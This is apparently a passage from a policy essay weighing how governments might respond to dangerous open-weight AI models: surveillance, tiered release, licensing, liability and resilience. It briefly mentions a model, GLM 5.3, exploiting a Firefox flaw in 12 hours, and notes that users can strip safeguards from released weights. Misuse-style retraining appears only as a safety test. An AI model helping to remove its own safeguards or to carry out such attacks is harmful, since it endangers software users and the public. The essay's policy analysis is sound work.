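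Bostrom accepts that such powers could support a tyranny, and says that his hypothesis is a reason to create them that other reasons might outweigh. The economist Bryan Caplan had already set out the main opposing reason in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have usually fallen through succession struggles, outside pressure or a loss of belief among their leaders, and Caplan fears that better surveillance and a world government would remove those weaknesses. A permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe on the same scale as those the surveillance was meant to prevent.

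Other critics doubt that control is the best protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, because they make people safer without giving anyone power over them. Bostrom also favours developing protective technology first. The two disagree mainly about what to do if defence cannot keep up, which has no general answer because it depends on which weapon people invent.

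The hypothesis is hard to use in policy because it gives no date for when a black ball will appear. The absence of one in the eighty years since the atomic bomb does not refute the hypothesis, and even if it is true, that does not show that any particular AI model is a black ball. GLM 5.3 clearly is not, since people have had it for months. A model that let an amateur make a pandemic virus might be one. A government that wants to search private computers should have to show evidence of such a danger from a specific model, not just the general possibility of a black ball.

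Surveillance is also likely to outlast the danger that justified it. The flaw that GLM 5.3 used to get round Firefox's protections lost its value when the developers fixed it on October 27, but inspection software on every computer would have remained. Enforcement would also tend to spread. A ban on every model above a fixed level of ability would apply first to data centres, then, as small models improve, to gaming computers within a year or so and later to laptops. Officials would have to watch more people every year to enforce the same law, unless they raised the threshold as defences improved.

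### What could governments prepare in advance?

If officials are likely to react harshly to a serious attack, people who want a narrower response can prepare one beforehand. This assumes that hurried officials use plans already at hand, and that plans written in calm periods are better. Both assumptions have some support. American officials had considered blacklisting Chinese AI companies well before Kimi K3 made the idea urgent, and November's chip rule included changes that observers already expected.

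Alexander disagrees about the effort, because he thinks a campaign for early restrictions would fail and use up goodwill. He thinks people worried about AI should wait for the first small disaster to build support for restrictions. But drafting a law takes far less effort than passing one. Researchers have begun to study what such a disaster might look like. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

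Four measures are the main candidates. An abusive government, for this comparison, is one that would use any new power against its critics.

| Measure | Safety | Dispersion of power | Under an abusive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release: the riskiest weights go first, or only, to verified users | Gives defenders time, unless the weights leak or a rival publishes a similar model | Most models stay open, but whoever verifies users gains influence | Officials could approve only their supporters |
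| Licensing above a danger threshold | Can stop a release while stopping it still works, but only at home | The strongest models stay with a few companies | A ready way to block unwelcome models |
| Liability for conduct | Deters people whom police can catch, and comes too late for a catastrophe | Models stay open | Vague offences could reach critics |
| Investment in resilience | Helps against attackers with any model, but slowly and unevenly | Models stay open, and small organisations gain if they get help | Few new powers, unless threat reporting becomes monitoring |

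A weak, voluntary kind of tiered release already exists. In August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is much shorter than the months defenders had with Mythos Preview, and users could remove the safeguards anyway. Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter system, in which credentialed researchers apply for the riskiest weights as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. But medical researchers rarely want to leak their data, and one person could publish a stolen model for everyone.

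The test for each tier matters as much as the waiting period. Before publishing its gpt-oss model in 2025, OpenAI retrained it to perform malicious tasks, which is the right test because users can do the same. OpenAI then released the model because it was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If every new model may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point, even though no single release looked reckless. A fixed threshold avoids this, but officials have to revise it when defences improve.

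Licensing offers the most protection against biological weapons, where a late response is least useful. It also does the most damage if the government is abusive. Court review and a short deadline would limit that damage in a democracy. They would help little in a state without independent courts, and foreign supporters of AI licensing should not expect such a state to apply it only to dangerous models.

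Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, would rather punish conduct than restrict code. He proposes prosecuting fraud and the theft of trade secrets, mostly under existing laws. He is also general counsel to a venture capital firm that invests in AI and stands to lose from restrictions on models. Punishing conduct suits ordinary crime, where most offenders fear prison and victims can recover. It does little to stop a foreign government's hackers or someone who expects to die in the attack. Governments can also abuse laws about conduct, as China did with its 2013 ruling on widely reposted falsehoods.

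Resilience has the fewest drawbacks. Some measures cost little, such as sending out security fixes sooner. GLM 5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. If users get a fix seven days after its publication, an attacker that fast has up to six and a half days to use the flaw, compared with up to 12 hours if they get it after one day. Özcan and colleagues also suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers regardless of which model advised them. The American military's research agency has published AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, so small teams can use them too. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee are hostile to Chinese models, but they also devote one group of recommendations to sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

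Governments should start by building resilience, because it helps even if every attempt to control models fails. Tiered release for models with dangerous cyber abilities would give them more time to build it. A biological licensing law is worth drafting now but not passing until tests show that an open model would substantially help an amateur make a weapon. A law that is ready to use is easier to misuse, so the draft should name the tests that bring it into force, apply to developers and hosting companies but not private users, and expire after two years unless the legislature renews it.
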